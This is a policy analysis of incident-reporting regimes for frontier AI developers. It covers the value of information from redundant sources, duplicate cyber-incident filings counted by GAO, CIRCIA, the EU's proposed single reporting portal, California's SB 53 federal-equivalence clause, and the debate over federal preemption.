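An auditor offers a test that detects 90% of broken filters and wrongly flags 5% of working ones. If the regulator suspends the agent only when the test flags the filter, the regulator has a 13.5% chance of paying the $2 million and a 1% chance of missing a broken filter. The expected cost falls from $2 million to $570,000, so the test is worth $1.43 million.

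A second test that was equally good and fully independent would be worth only about $170,000, because the first has already prevented most of the loss. The second test would be worth nothing if its auditor copied the first auditor's results.

An independent source can still have no value if it never changes the regulator's decision. Suppose users complain about 60% of broken filters and 30% of working ones. If the auditor's test flags the filter, the chance that it is broken is 67%, and if users don't complain, it falls to 53%. If the test finds no problem, the chance is about 1.2%, and complaints raise it to 2.3%. The regulator should suspend the agent whenever the chance exceeds 6.7%, the point at which the expected harm equals the loss from suspending it. Complaints would reduce the regulator's uncertainty, so their conditional mutual information is above zero, but they never move the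 chance across 6.7%.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) also organises reporting around decisions. It lists information that could help governments, developers and independent experts choose a response, including harm, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities. For instance, a report that a model has new hacking abilities could lead national security officials to propose further tests.

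A source can also become valuable when the regulator gains new powers. The supervisors that Wills proposes could delay a release or demand changes based on an internal document. An office that can only publish annual totals would gain much less from the same document. If a regulator finds that a good source changes no decisions, it should check whether it lacks the staff or legal authority to respond before concluding that the source is useless.

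The calculation leaves out some benefits. A developer may report more honestly because it knows that victims and employees can contradict it, even if they never do. The regulator may also need a second source to prove a case in court after it has decided to act. And nobody can assign probabilities to a kind of incident they haven't imagined, so broad sources such as an open complaints channel tend to look worse in these calculations than they are.

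### One incident and several forms

When a developer sends the same account of an incident to several authorities, it creates duplicates. If developers sent identical reports of 15 incidents a year to California, New York and Illinois, the three states would receive 45 reports about the same 15 incidents.

The copies do protect against a failure by one recipient. OpenAI's email about the Medicare intrusion went unread for almost 36 hours, and a second recipient might have opened it sooner. But a shared system that forwards a single report to every relevant authority gives the same protection, and the developer only has to write the report once. Kolt and colleagues suggest that different bodies may be best placed to receive different information, such as a cyber-security agency for hacking risks. They also argue that a recipient needs secure systems, technical competence, independence, and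 the authority and resources to respond.

American cyber-security rules show how far duplicate filing can go. In September 2023, the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 active requirements to report cyber incidents at 22 federal agencies, with seven more on the way, according to IT Brew's *Cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex, federal report finds* (2023). In July 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a wider count in GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026):

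| What GAO counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Cyber-security regulations that apply to private companies | 117 |
| Regulations that require companies to report incidents, plans or audits | 80 |
| Separate reporting requirements in those 80 regulations | At least 125 |
| Regulations that require incident reports | 48, from 27 agencies |
| Incident-reporting regulations in financial services | 15 |

GAO calls these requirements "potentially duplicative". It compared the types of report that regulations require but did not count how often a company sends the same facts twice. Any two of the 48 incident rules might apply to different companies or cover different events. The figures therefore give an upper limit on duplication. Similarly, matching incidents to company filings by type of risk overstated how many incidents those filings disclosed.

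Companies' complaints are more direct evidence of the burden. Participants in GAO's industry panels said incident reporting was often duplicative, and several said it took time away from responding to attacks. The rules also differ on what counts as an incident, when the deadline starts and what the report must contain, so a company can't always copy one form into another.

Congress tried to address this in 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). It will require companies in critical sectors to report substantial incidents to the cyber-security agency CISA within 72 hours. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) describes an exception for companies that report to another federal agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. CISA submitted the final rule for White House review on 1 October 2026, and the review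 was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

Four years after the law passed, companies therefore have neither the new duty nor the exception. Other efforts have also stalled. In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security made eight recommendations for harmonising reports, and by May 2026 it had not reported on their status.

On 9 November, CISA updated its own reporting form to use the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods, so that staff can compare reports and connect incidents that look unrelated. An AI regulator could benefit from doing the same, because shared terms make it easier to match a developer's report with a victim's.

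### Europe's single entry point

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed one EU-wide portal for reports of cyber and data incidents under five existing laws, including the GDPR and NIS2, the EU's main cyber-security directive. ENISA, the EU's cyber-security agency, would run it. The list of laws in Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR* doesn't include the AI Act, so an AI developer might still have to report the same intrusion outside the portal.

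Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that several member states opposed the portal because they considered it complex and feared that a single entry point could endanger information systems and national security. CENTR, which represents Europe's national internet domain registries, warns that the portal would make reporting less resilient and weaken the relationship between operators and their authorities. It also argues that the portal would help relatively few companies, because a company based in the EU typically already answers to one member state's authority.

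The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. They want a national entry point in each member state and an EU-level information point instead of the single portal, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Negotiations will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, so neither the portal nor the governments' alternative is law.

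The security objection to a single portal is that it creates a common cause of failure. If attackers disabled the portal, every authority that relied on it would stop receiving reports, and if they broke in, they could read about weaknesses across the EU. National portals would limit the damage to one country. A central portal could reduce the harm from an outage with a backup route, such as a telephone line, and the harm from a break-in by forwarding reports without storing them.

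The Commission also proposed to raise the threshold at which organisations must tell authorities about a breach of personal data. This would save paperwork by leaving some breaches unreported. An AI regulator has good reason to separate this measure from the shared portal, which removes copies of a report, because a higher threshold could remove the only report a victim makes of an intrusion by somebody else's agent.

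### Federal reports in place of state ones

California's SB 53 provides a way to avoid duplicate filing. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements for reporting critical safety incidents are equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rules then counts as complying with the state's reporting section to the extent that it follows them. If it breaks them, it also violates SB 53. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rules no longer qualify.

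This arrangement preserves California's power to enforce the duty, but not necessarily its access to the reports. Under SB 53, the federal rules need not require any report to California, so the state could stop receiving incident notices directly and depend on a federal agency to pass them on. Before it designates any federal rule, California should secure an agreement to receive a copy of every report automatically, which would still let the developer file only once.

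Congress hasn't yet passed a comprehensive AI law that California could designate. A discussion draft from June 2026 would have required reports to both federal and state regulators by SB 53's deadlines, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Its drafters later split it into separate bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to report safety incidents and accept reviews by independent organisations, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

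The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on incident reporting. On 19 November, one of its sponsors announced a change that would preserve state laws that are more protective, but the new text was not public when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) appeared ten days later. The original wording might have prevented a state from adding a duty to report intrusions that hurt nobody, such as the one at Hugging Face. With the change, a state could add that duty and still accept a federal form for everything else.

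### Lighter reporting or more overlap

Supporters of lighter reporting argue that companies should spend their time preventing incidents instead of describing them to several offices. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, wants one national standard and warns that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that CCIA assumes would follow. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is almost no help in working out what a second incident report costs.

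The burden of duplicate reports depends mostly on how many incidents the law covers. If developers together had to file 15 reports a year with each of three states, they would file 30 extra copies. At 20 hours each, these would take 600 hours, which is trivial for companies of this size. If the law covered each of the 90 incidents a month that the developer's classifier detected in the earlier example, that company alone would file about 2,160 extra copies a year and need more than 20 people to write them. Legislators who want to widen the definition of an incident should therefore agree on a common form first.

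The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues more broadly for light regulation. It praises the voluntary commitments that leading developers made with the White House because companies can choose their own auditors without waiting for the government to license any, and auditors may find flaws before anyone gets hurt. It suggests that the FTC could act against a company that breaks its public promise. It also admits that the commitments don't define "robust" controls or bind new developers that never signed.

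For a regulator worried about redundancy, the larger weakness is that the developer runs the internal controls and selects the auditor.

Those who favour more overlap want evidence gathered while nobody knows which risks will prove serious. In a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and others describe SB 53 as a way to generate such evidence, and call on California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, argues that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. Keith reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center accepts that a federal law could bring consistency, but wants Congress to match the strongest state protections.

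Schruers and Butler both want common rules and disagree mainly about how strict those rules should be. A single reporting form with the widest definition would give each authority more information than it gets now, while one with the narrowest would give some of them less. Neither form would give the regulator a source outside the developer. Differences among state laws can show which definition works best, as Fiefia hopes, but only if someone compares the reports filed under them.

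The case for overlap is strongest for sources that separate parties hold, such as victims' notices, whistleblower channels and the government's own tests. In the example, the first two cost 1 unit each, and the three together still reveal 70 incidents if the developer provides nothing. There is little reason to keep a third or fourth copy of the developer's own report.

Keeping an unnecessary source has a visible yearly cost, but a regulator that closes a necessary one may never discover the mistake, because the evidence of it would have been in the missing reports. The regulator can reduce this risk by closing a source for a fixed period, keeping the legal power to reopen it, and continuing to collect a small random sample of what the source would have reported.
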